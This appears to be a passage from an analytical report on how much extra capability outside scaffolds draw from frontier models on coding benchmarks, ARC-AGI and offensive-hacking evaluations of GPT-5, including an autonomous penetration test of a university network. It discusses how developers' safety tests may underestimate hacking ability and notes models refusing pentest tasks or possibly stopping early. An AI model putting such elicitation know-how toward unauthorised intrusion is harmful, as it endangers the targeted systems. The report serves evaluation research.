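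METR looked for reasons why the products might have underperformed. It raised the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. It also read transcripts and corrected cases where the grader had rejected right answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. The products were still at a disadvantage because both are designed for a person at the keyboard, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when no user was there to reply. METR thought that prompting the agents not to give up early could moderately improve their performance. METR's scaffolds also had a small advantage, because each model was paired with the one that preliminary runs suggested suited it better.

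The result surprised some readers. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that much of the recent progress in real coding work had come from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR missed it by using a harness that was "almost certainly worse". It also wrongly claimed that METR didn't test models inside those products; METR had been trying Claude Code since April 2025. The essay may still be right about everyday work, because a scaffold that helps a programmer supervise an agent could be worth a lot to a customer without raising scores on tasks where the agent works alone.

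Although Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned their products for their own models and METR hadn't tuned its scaffolds for any model family, neither the products nor the scaffolds brought out much capability that the other didn't. This fits the idea that training had already brought out most of what a coding scaffold used to add, at least on METR's tasks.

### Terminal-Bench and the labs' own products

Terminal-Bench supports the commercial claim less. Each task gives the agent written instructions and a command line on an isolated computer, and a test script checks the state of that computer at the end. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. Guo and colleagues found 20 models on its public leaderboard with scores in at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold scores was 13.6 points, and the gap was at least 10 points for 14 of the 20 models.

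Some of the lowest scores came from the labs' own products. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, a system that searches automatically for a better scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in TongAgents. The other scaffolds beat the labs' products by about 18 and 21 points in coding, where the claim predicts the smallest gains. However, the baselines are leaderboard entries, and a lab's launch score may come from a different scaffold.

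Part of the gains comes from more computing. In Meta-Harness, Opus 4.6 read a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt, more than nine times as many as in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Another part comes from faulty tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes a revision that fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Some depended on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or memory for a correct solution, and others had tests that didn't match the instructions. After these fixes, Opus 4.6 rose from 58.0% to 70.1% in Claude Code but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in Terminus 2, which reversed the order of the two scaffolds.

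Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) explains that the benchmark's developers built Terminus to compare models, partly because commercial agents often stop to ask for a user's approval. It serves as a neutral baseline for the labs' products. The next table gives Snorkel AI's figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, except for GPT-6 Astra's Terminus 2 score, which comes from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026).

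| Model | Developer's product | Terminus 2 | Product's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 54.8% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.2% | 78.0% | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 87.3% | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.1% | 63.8% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9% | 66.1% | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 80.5% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.8% | 73.9% | −8.1 |

Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard agrees to within a point on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Most of the recent scores have a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the small leads could be noise.

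The gap between scaffolds narrowed most clearly for OpenAI's models, and the ceiling on scores doesn't explain why. Moving GPT-5.4 from the neutral Terminus 2 scaffold to OpenAI's own Codex removed half of its failures. The same switch removed about a quarter for GPT-5.5 and almost none for Astra, although different evaluators ran Astra in the two scaffolds and may have used different settings. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's best model performed about as well in Terminus 2 as in Codex. Anthropic's models show no such trend.

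Commercial interest evidently doesn't guarantee that a lab will build a good scaffold. Google wants programmers as customers as much as its rivals do, but with Gemini 3 Pro, an outside scaffold intended only for measurement beat Google's own product by 8 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Snorkel AI gives two sets of figures that disagree. The two scaffolds tie in one set, and Terminus 2 leads by 3.6 points in the other.

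Launch scores tend to be higher than outsiders can reproduce. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on version 2.1, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). Anthropic got about 81% from the same model in mini-SWE-agent, and the official leaderboard has 83.4% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% in Anthropic's table and 78.9% in OpenAI's. Each lab presents its own model in a more favourable set-up than its rival does. An outsider's scaffold may therefore seem to lower a model's score when compared with the launch score, but raise it when compared with a rival's table.

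OpenAI now also sells the kind of improvement that outsiders used to supply. R&D World lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8% and its "Ultra" mode, in which several agents share the work, at 91.9%.

### A seller that reports a draw

GitHub sells Copilot, a coding agent that can run models from several labs. In 2026 it compared Copilot with Claude Code on two Anthropic models and with Codex on two OpenAI models, using the same context size and medium reasoning effort. On SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, GitHub reported "effective parity" in completed tasks, with differences no larger than the variation between runs. It advertised Copilot's lower token use rather than a higher completion rate.

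This result is more convincing than a claimed win would be, because GitHub would have gained from reporting a win. But the test held settings equal for fairness, so it doesn't measure how much an outsider could add with higher reasoning effort, more attempts or more compute.

Niche programming languages offer a test within coding, since labs have less reason to train for them than for Python. Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* applies the SWE-bench method to AL, the language of its Business Central business software. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 67.9% of the bugs when run in Claude Code and 65.9% in Copilot, while Opus 4.6 did slightly better in Copilot. So the choice of scaffold matters little here as well. However, neither scaffold was built for AL, and one with AL documentation and tools might do much better.

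GitHub has claimed a larger gain for HydraFusion, a system that divides a job among several models. IT Brief UK reported that the system scored 4.9 points above Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at an estimated 67% lower cost. On another coding test, DeepSWE, GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* puts it within 1.5 points of Opus 5 at 36% lower cost. The comparison is weak evidence about elicitation because a second model can supply abilities that the first one doesn't have, though customers may care only about the result and the price.

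### What a saturated coding score measures

Small gains from outside scaffolds would mean little if the benchmarks had become too easy to show large ones. Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 can now be solved by at least one system, and the best scores are close to 90%. These scores reflect real success at the tasks, since the test scripts check working results and the revision removed many known faults, but they are weaker evidence of coding ability in general.

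Terminal-Bench's developers released version 3.0 because leading models' scores had bunched together near the top. Terminal-Bench reports that Fable 5 in Claude Code fell from 83.8% on version 2.1 to 33.8% on version 3.0, and Opus 4.8 fell from 78.9% to 21.1%. The gap between them grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. The score gap between scaffolds could also widen on harder tasks.

The fall exaggerates how much programming ability was missing, because version 3.0 covers more kinds of work, including computer-aided design files, musical scores and business decisions, and some of its limits were too tight. The next version, 4.0, gave every task eight hours, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight more, two of them because solutions had become public. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* is 67.2%, which leaves considerable room for improvement.

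That makes versions 4.0 and 4.1 better places to look for gains from outside scaffolds. In Snorkel AI's summary of version 4.1, a system called Copilot Fusion ranks first with 71.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 65.8%. The 5.4-point lead suggests that work on scaffolds still improves results on hard coding tasks, but the summary doesn't list the models Copilot Fusion uses. A fair test would run Opus 5.5 as the only model in several scaffolds, with the same budget for each.

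### The same models on web tasks

The commercial claim holds only if coding gains are small *relative* to gains elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also collected scores on WebArena, in which agents shop, post messages and manage content on websites modelled on real ones. Software checks most of the results, so WebArena is easy to grade, like the coding tests.

GPT-4o scored between 19.2% and 54.6% on web tasks, depending on the scaffold, and the best scaffold eliminated 44% of the failures seen with the worst. On SWE-bench Verified, the best scaffold eliminated only 20%. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 51.2% and 71.6% on web tasks, a 42% reduction in failures, but its two SWE-bench scores were only 2 points apart, an 8% reduction. If labs expected less revenue from web agents than from coding when they trained these models, the claim about commercial incentives predicts this pattern, and ease of grading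 doesn't account for it.

The comparison is rough because the web systems differ in budgets, search methods and sometimes extra training, and because web scaffolds have to turn pages into something a model can read, which is hardly an issue with code. Simply running Gemini 3 Pro outside Google's product also raised its Terminal-Bench score by 8 points. Coding results therefore fit the claim well on SWE-bench, where developers' own scores were already the best available, but only loosely on Terminal-Bench. Outsiders beat two labs' products there by wide margins in early 2026, partly because of extra computing and faulty tasks.

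## ARC-AGI and outside gains on a famous benchmark

Coding brings a lab both customers and publicity, so heavy investment in it doesn't show which of the two the lab wanted. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, separates the two motives, because customers don't buy models to solve coloured-grid puzzles but labs like to advertise that their models can. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that four labs included ARC-AGI scores in their model cards in 2025. OpenAI put a score of 99.9% in the opening lines of its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders should find few easy gains left on ARC-AGI if publicity alone makes labs use them up, and many if labs follow sales.

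### Puzzles that come with their own test

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same unstated rule, such as completing a pattern or erasing everything except the largest shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that puzzles typically have only two to six examples, and that the rule changes from one puzzle to the next.

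The examples also let a system check a guess. An outside system can have a model write its proposed rule as a program, run the program on the example grids and compare the results with the right answers. If they differ, the system returns the error to the model, which tries again. Chollet and colleagues call this a refinement loop and describe it as the defining theme of 2025. Some systems also produce several candidate answers and have a judge choose one. An entry by Noemon on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* does this with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

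The start-up Poetiq had the best-known loop of late 2025. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reported that it scored 54% on ARC Prize's unpublished puzzles, at $30.57 per puzzle, a result ARC Prize had verified. The loop used Gemini 3 Pro without fine-tuning, according to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google's Gemini 3*. The best commercial model on ARC Prize's list at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro was also on sale, so it can't have scored higher than that on its own, and the loop must have added at least 16 points to its score.

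Some of this gain came from spending more on computing, but Google had also tried that. Its Deep Think version of Gemini 3, which reasons for much longer, scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle. Poetiq beat Deep Think by 9 points at 40% of the price. Goemans and colleagues cite Poetiq as an example of outsiders finding a better scaffold than the developer had found before release.

### How quickly the labs caught up

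Labs' models had overtaken outside systems before. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025) noted that Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think had far outperformed the earlier agents of two independent developers, Pang and Berman. Over the following year, the lead on ARC-AGI-2 changed several times.

| Date | System | Built by | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | Poetiq's loop with Gemini 3 Pro | Outsider | 54% |
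| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 54.2% |
| 3 February 2026 | Johan Land's system | Outsider | 72.9% |
| 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, new version | Google | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 95.8% |

Land's score was nearly 19 points above the score IntuitionLabs gives for GPT-5.2 Pro. This gap is between an outside system and the best model of the previous December. It would show a gain on the same model only if Land had used GPT-5.2 Pro alone, so it is weaker evidence about elicitation than Poetiq's result.

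Google passed Land's result nine days after it appeared, too soon to have trained a model in response. Google must already have been working on the same puzzles, or on reasoning that carried over to them. The price had also fallen by July, when Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described the cost per puzzle as negligible for GPT-5.6 Sol's scores above 90%.

A new model that beats an older model in a scaffold could still gain a lot from a scaffold of its own. Poetiq soon showed this with GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9% alone. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Poetiq claimed 75% with its loop, at under $8 per puzzle and with no adjustment for the new model. The 75% comes from published puzzles and the 52.9% probably doesn't, so the 22-point difference is only a rough estimate of the loop's effect. But the loop could evidently still improve OpenAI's model after it had matched Poetiq's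 earlier score. By July, little room for improvement remained, as GPT-5.6 Sol was within 7.5 points of the maximum.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with simple video games. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions, but not the rules or the goal. It has to work those out by experimenting, then play through levels that build on what it has learned.

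The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level as (human actions ÷ agent's actions)², capped at 1. An agent that needs 20 actions where the human benchmark is 10 gets 25% for the level. An agent that forgets what it has learned loses points by wasting actions on the early levels, and it may never reach the later ones, which count for more.

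Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. ARC Prize tested them without custom scaffolds because it wanted to measure the models, not the skill of the people who had built software around them. An early experiment with Duke University supported that choice. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that had a scaffold hand-built for it and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

More general scaffolds soon did well too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, describes one by Symbolica AI in which a lead agent leaves all the playing to subagents. They report back in short summaries, so the lead agent's record of the game stays small. This system solved all three games that were public at the time. In May, ARC Prize's community leaderboard listed DreamTeam, with six agents sharing a workspace, at 38.1% and another outside system at 63.1% on the public games. The best official model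 score was still below 2%.

The clearest gain with the same model came in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in ARC Prize's official test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 95.35% with the same model in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their scaffold, Schema, has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan with it. Their headline figure of 99% came from a combination of two Claude models, so it is less useful for this comparison.

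The 95.35% score is probably somewhat inflated. Zeng and colleagues reported it themselves, using publicly available games. They also reran each game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. These choices could explain some of the 82-point gain, but hardly most of it.

Other outside scores are harder to interpret. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported a perfect score with GPT-5.6 in a system whose agents learn from one another. Google's small Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 96.42% on the same set by reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. The games are supposed to test whether an agent can discover the rules, and an agent with a manual no longer has to.

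In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build their own scaffolds, play five games and revise the code twice, in 27 separate lines of development. Scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and revisions often failed to carry over to other games or broke something that had worked. So the models could reach at least some of their hidden ability without a human designer, though not reliably.

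### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

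OpenAI instead trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and, when a conversation grows too long, to summarise it and carry on, a step called compaction. ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, accepted the method. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that he objected to harnesses built for the benchmark but not to general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published the results on the model's launch day in September. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction. The figures below, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's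 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, are for unpublished games, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
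| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Changing the reasoning effort shifts the score by about 3 points with the adapter and by 45 on the Standard harness. Longer reasoning before each move apparently helps most when the model has lost its earlier conclusions and has to reconstruct them. The adapter also cost less at every setting, so extra computing can't explain its advantage.

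The 37-point gap between the best scores measures how much Astra relies on a memory system that OpenAI had built, trained its models to use and put into its products. It is not a post-release gain, because OpenAI advertised the higher score at launch. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that any developer can switch on the same memory features. OpenAI needs them for long coding sessions regardless of ARC-AGI. Some of Astra's success on ARC-AGI, which has no customers, therefore looks like a by-product of OpenAI's commercial work.

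Memory wasn't enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in July and reached only 38.3%. Astra was also better at working out the games. ARC Prize found that it recorded objects, rules and planned moves in its own compact notation. In July, outsiders had to use Schema to make GPT-5.6 Sol do something similar, by requiring it to write the rules as a program. By September, Astra did this without such a requirement, though there is no evidence that OpenAI copied Schema.

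Publicity did affect how people heard about the result. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9%, scored with the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison, with both models on the Standard harness, is 62.7% with 7.8%. OpenAI's draft for journalists had given 98.6%, the same as ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, but the published post used 99.9%, which came from a different setting.

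### Results from October to December 2026

Google and Anthropic caught up within about ten weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. GPT-6.2 Astra then reached 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives Standard harness scores for three of these models. Fable 5.2's higher score presumably comes from an adapter too, although the list doesn't name the harness.

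| Model | Standard harness | Higher score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |

On the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads Argon by 31 points, although the four models' higher scores are almost equal. Anthropic's model depends least on special handling of its context, and Google's depends on it most.

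Smaller and cheaper models haven't caught up. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Outsiders may still get large gains from models like these, as the Gemini 3.7 Flash result suggests.

Outside teams also did well in ARC Prize's annual competition. Faisal reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The winning systems run offline, though, so they can't use GPT or Claude. Their scores reflect what outsiders can build with models they control and don't measure what the labs left undiscovered in their own models.

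### Whether fame limits outside gains or shortens them

ARC-AGI was already famous when Poetiq and Zeng et al. found their gains, which suggests that publicity doesn't make a lab bring out all of an ability before launch. The gains were larger than most in coding, where the spread between scaffolds on SWE-bench had narrowed to a few points.

ARC Prize's rules explain part of this. A lab gets no official credit for a scaffold built to solve the puzzles, so even a lab that values a good score has little reason to build one. It can improve its official result through training or through general features such as compaction. Schema used the kind of elicitation that the rules exclude. A benchmark's publicity therefore rewards only the work that its leaderboard counts, which leaves many other improvements for outsiders to find.

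These leads didn't last, however. OpenAI matched Poetiq's verified score within a month, and Google overtook Land in nine days. Astra, tested on unpublished games and without a game-specific scaffold, equalled Schema's July result by early September. A tester who took a launch score as the limit of a model's ability would have badly underestimated the model, but the next generation of models usually closed the gap within months.

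Whether fame caused this is less certain, because the models were improving at nearly everything. The best check is an obscure benchmark of the same kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes one called Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, against about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models and 1.5% for Opus 4.8. On Witness, it only tied with Fable 5 and beat Opus 4.8 by a much smaller margin. It did very well on a game with common mechanics but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined its rules in a less familiar way.

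Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the ARC-AGI-3 type, whose format was public before Anthropic finished Opus 5. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to better reasoning, and Anthropic hasn't explained it. Witness is a single test by one developer and can't show what was in the training data. Still, ease of grading is unlikely to explain the difference, since a computer can score both sets of games. Opus 5 improved most on the games that journalists were watching, as we would expect if publicity speeds up labs' work on an ability they hadn't fully brought out at launch.

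## GPT-5 and offensive hacking in 2025

If outsiders get much more hacking ability out of a model than its developer did, difficulty of grading is unlikely to be the reason, because many hacking exercises have automatic graders. OpenAI also didn't promote hacking as a use of GPT-5 when it launched the model on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names writing, coding and health as the common uses of ChatGPT in which the company had improved the model, and it covers hacking in the part on tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI reported no real progress in hacking, but eight days later a security company reported a great deal.

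### OpenAI's launch tests

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the solver has to find a hidden string. The challenges ranged from high-school to professional level. GPT-5's main reasoning version did about as well as o3, the model it replaced, and o3 still had the best score on the professional challenges.

OpenAI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack. GPT-5 had 30 attempts at each of five scenarios and completed none of them without help. Given a rough plan, it occasionally completed two of the easier ones. A smaller model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, completed one scenario twice without help, and with a plan it became the first model to complete the only scenario that OpenAI rated above light difficulty. OpenAI thought GPT-5 probably did worse because it tended to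 produce shorter runs. The smaller model is unlikely to have known more about hacking, so GPT-5 probably didn't use all of its ability even in OpenAI's own test.

OpenAI warned that its results were probably lower bounds, because more scaffolding or better elicitation could raise them substantially. It still concluded that GPT-5 fell short of its threshold for high cyber risk.

OpenAI's way of scoring the CTF challenges may also have hidden some progress. It ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. On the usual calculation, a challenge that the model solves once in 16 attempts scores 75%, because a random 12 of the 16 will include the successful attempt three times in four. Two successes give 95%, and five or more give 100%, the same score as solving it every time. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can solve a challenge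 at all, but it barely reflects improvements in reliability.

Irregular, an outside security company then called Pattern Labs, found an improvement over o3 before the launch. It ran GPT-5 on its own set of challenges and tried to elicit the model's best performance. GPT-5 solved 17 of the 18 easy challenges, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It solved several that o3 had failed, and did better than o3 on those that both could solve. OpenAI published these results in the same system card as its own finding that GPT-5 and o3 performed about equally.

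### A new model in XBOW's old scaffold

XBOW sells automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a customer's systems with permission and reports the weaknesses it finds. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the product's success rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79% when the company put GPT-5 into it. The median number of steps the agent needed to build a working attack fell from 24 to 17. XBOW also repeated the previous week's demonstration on live targets, and the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

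Readers tended to credit the scaffold. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, wrote that XBOW had put GPT-5 into its powerful harness and "unlocked a beast". De Moor and Ziegler encouraged this reading by saying the platform had brought out dormant abilities in the model.

XBOW kept the same scaffold and changed the model. Its benchmark score was 55% with a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and 79% with GPT-5, so the 24-point difference comes from the change of models. To measure what the scaffold added, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same benchmark with and without it, but de Moor and Ziegler give no score for GPT-5 alone. The doubling on live targets has the same problem, so neither result measures a post-release gain.

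XBOW's scores had also been rising with each new model for months. Kellogg reads the company's chart as showing about 25% with Sonnet 3.7, 45% with Sonnet 4 and just under 60% with Claude Opus 4.1. These readings are rough (Kellogg puts GPT-5 at about 85%, not 79%), but they suggest that GPT-5 beat the best earlier single model by about 20 points.

XBOW's report is better evidence about OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had found GPT-5 and o3 about equal, but De Moor and Ziegler wrote that they had got little benefit from o3, while GPT-5 was the best model they had ever used. They didn't publish a score for o3, and attacking websites isn't the same task as solving CTF challenges, so both results can be true. Still, Irregular had also found GPT-5 stronger than o3, and XBOW's account of how GPT-5 was better fits the weakness in pass@12: the agent found harder flaws and also found the same flaws more consistently.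 In a single run it found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the older mixture had found, while the older mixture found only 23% of GPT-5's.

De Moor and Ziegler admitted that they didn't know why GPT-5 worked so well. Early reasoning models had done worse than ordinary ones in their system because they spent too long planning an attack before gathering any information. GPT-5 explored more readily. It also wrote long, correct sequences of terminal commands, which they thought probably came from training that emphasized this skill more. Writing such commands is a programming skill, so if they are right, GPT-5 became better at hacking partly because OpenAI had made it better at programming.

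All of this comes from XBOW, a company with a product to sell, and rests on a benchmark that nobody else can run. XBOW is slightly more credible because it admitted that GPT-5 sometimes produced false findings that XBOW's automatic checker accepted as real.

### Live competitions without a specialist scaffold

A second outside test used hardly any scaffolding. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the research group Palisade entered GPT-5 in three live hacking competitions. The researchers pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a short standard prompt, or used Codex. GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 teams in the hardest competition, and 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518 in the other two. The organisers had written new challenges for these events, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

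The rankings sound more impressive than the ten challenges GPT-5 solved across all three events. In the hardest event, the 368 teams were all those that had solved at least one challenge, so many of the teams GPT-5 beat may have solved very few. People also helped slightly by choosing the events and showing ChatGPT the error message when a solution failed. Without a run of o3 in the same competitions, the result doesn't show whether OpenAI had missed an improvement.

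The work by Reworr and colleagues points to one gap in OpenAI's testing. For the three challenges it describes in detail, it gives solving times for GPT-5 Pro, a setting that uses extra computing power to follow several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI didn't repeat its safety tests in that setting because it judged the ordinary version's results a good enough guide. Any ChatGPT customer who paid for Pro could therefore use a stronger configuration than the one OpenAI had tested for hacking.

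### GPT-5 in several scaffolds on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison that XBOW's report lacks. The researchers ran GPT-5 in several scaffolds against the same target, a large research university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They also paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack it, and asked them to work for at least ten hours.

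The researchers had built one of the scaffolds, ARTEMIS, themselves. Its supervising agent keeps a task list and notes, starts other agents to follow up leads, and summarises progress so that work can continue for many hours. A separate module checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it.

Each valid finding earned D + E + W points. D rates how hard the flaw was to detect and E how hard it was to exploit, each on a scale from 1 to 10. W is a bonus for severity, from 1 for a minor flaw to 8 for a critical one. A participant who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it received −0.2E instead of E. The formula therefore rewards difficult attacks more than a client might, because a client would want to know about the easy ones first.

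| Scaffold | Model | Valid findings | Severity points | Complexity points | Total | Professionals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 | 5 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 2 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 | 0 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 | 0 |
| ARTEMIS | Mixture | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 | 9 |

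The first three rows compare GPT-5's results in different scaffolds. It beat half of the professionals in ARTEMIS, only two in Codex, and none in CyAgent, an academic scaffold. So a customer who ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's own product, would have seen a much weaker hacker than the researchers saw.

The difference between beating five professionals and beating two depends on small margins. ARTEMIS beat the fifth professional by 0.2 points, and Codex fell 0.4 points short of beating a third. Codex and ARTEMIS scored almost the same for severity, so most of the 14.6-point gap between them comes from the complexity ratings. Codex's score implies that it confirmed one hard-to-exploit flaw without exploiting it. Exploiting the flaw would have added 8.4 points to its score, closing more than half of the gap. Each scaffold had only one run with GPT-5, and Lin and colleagues say their samples were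 too small for meaningful statistical tests.

The scaffolds also worked for very different lengths of time. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent stopped in just under two hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. ARTEMIS runs modified copies of Codex under a supervisor, so comparing it with Codex is close to comparing a long series of supervised Codex sessions with a single short one. ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour with GPT-5. Restarting plain Codex repeatedly for ten hours would show how much of ARTEMIS's advantage comes from the supervisor and how much from the longer running time.

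This matches what OpenAI saw in its cyber ranges, where GPT-5 also tended to produce short runs. In both cases GPT-5 seems to have lacked persistence more than knowledge of hacking. Lin and colleagues found further signs of this when they gave ARTEMIS, their own scaffold, hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With enough help, it found each flaw at least once. They concluded that its main difficulty was recognising where to look. So even ARTEMIS hadn't brought out everything GPT-5 could do.

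XBOW found GPT-5 far better than a mixture of Sonnet and Gemini, but ARTEMIS got its best result with a mixture. It scored 95.2 with supervisors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and with Sonnet 4 running the other agents. With GPT-5, it scored 53.2. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the models, but the mixture also switched supervisors between sessions and cost about three times as much. Either way, GPT-5's lead in XBOW's product didn't carry over to a different scaffold and target.

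The university's staff knew about the test and allowed some actions they would normally have blocked, so the scores are weak evidence of how any of the agents would do against an alert defender. The study received an unrestricted gift from OpenAI, although its results were unflattering to Codex.

### Refusals and the missing gain on CTF challenges

Refusals explain some of the differences between scaffolds, but probably not the one between Codex and ARTEMIS. Claude Code (with Sonnet 4) and the penetration-testing scaffold MAPTA (with GPT-5) both scored zero because the models refused the task. The same models did not refuse in ARTEMIS. The 53.2-point gap between GPT-5 in MAPTA and GPT-5 in ARTEMIS is therefore unrelated to OpenAI's failure to develop the ability. A third scaffold, Incalmo, also scored zero with GPT-5, but because its fixed sequence of steps got stuck early on.

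Lin and colleagues report no refusal by GPT-5 in Codex, and it submitted seven findings in its short session. It could still have held back in subtler ways, for example by stopping early instead of going on to exploit a flaw. To check, someone would have to read the transcripts for signs of this, or repeat the test with a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI hadn't trained to refuse.

Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges. It solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference of about one challenge, which they attributed to chance. The ARTEMIS scaffold had nearly tripled GPT-5's score on a live network but made almost no difference on CTF challenges. The researchers had expected this because ARTEMIS helps with planning across many machines, and a CTF challenge usually involves only one.

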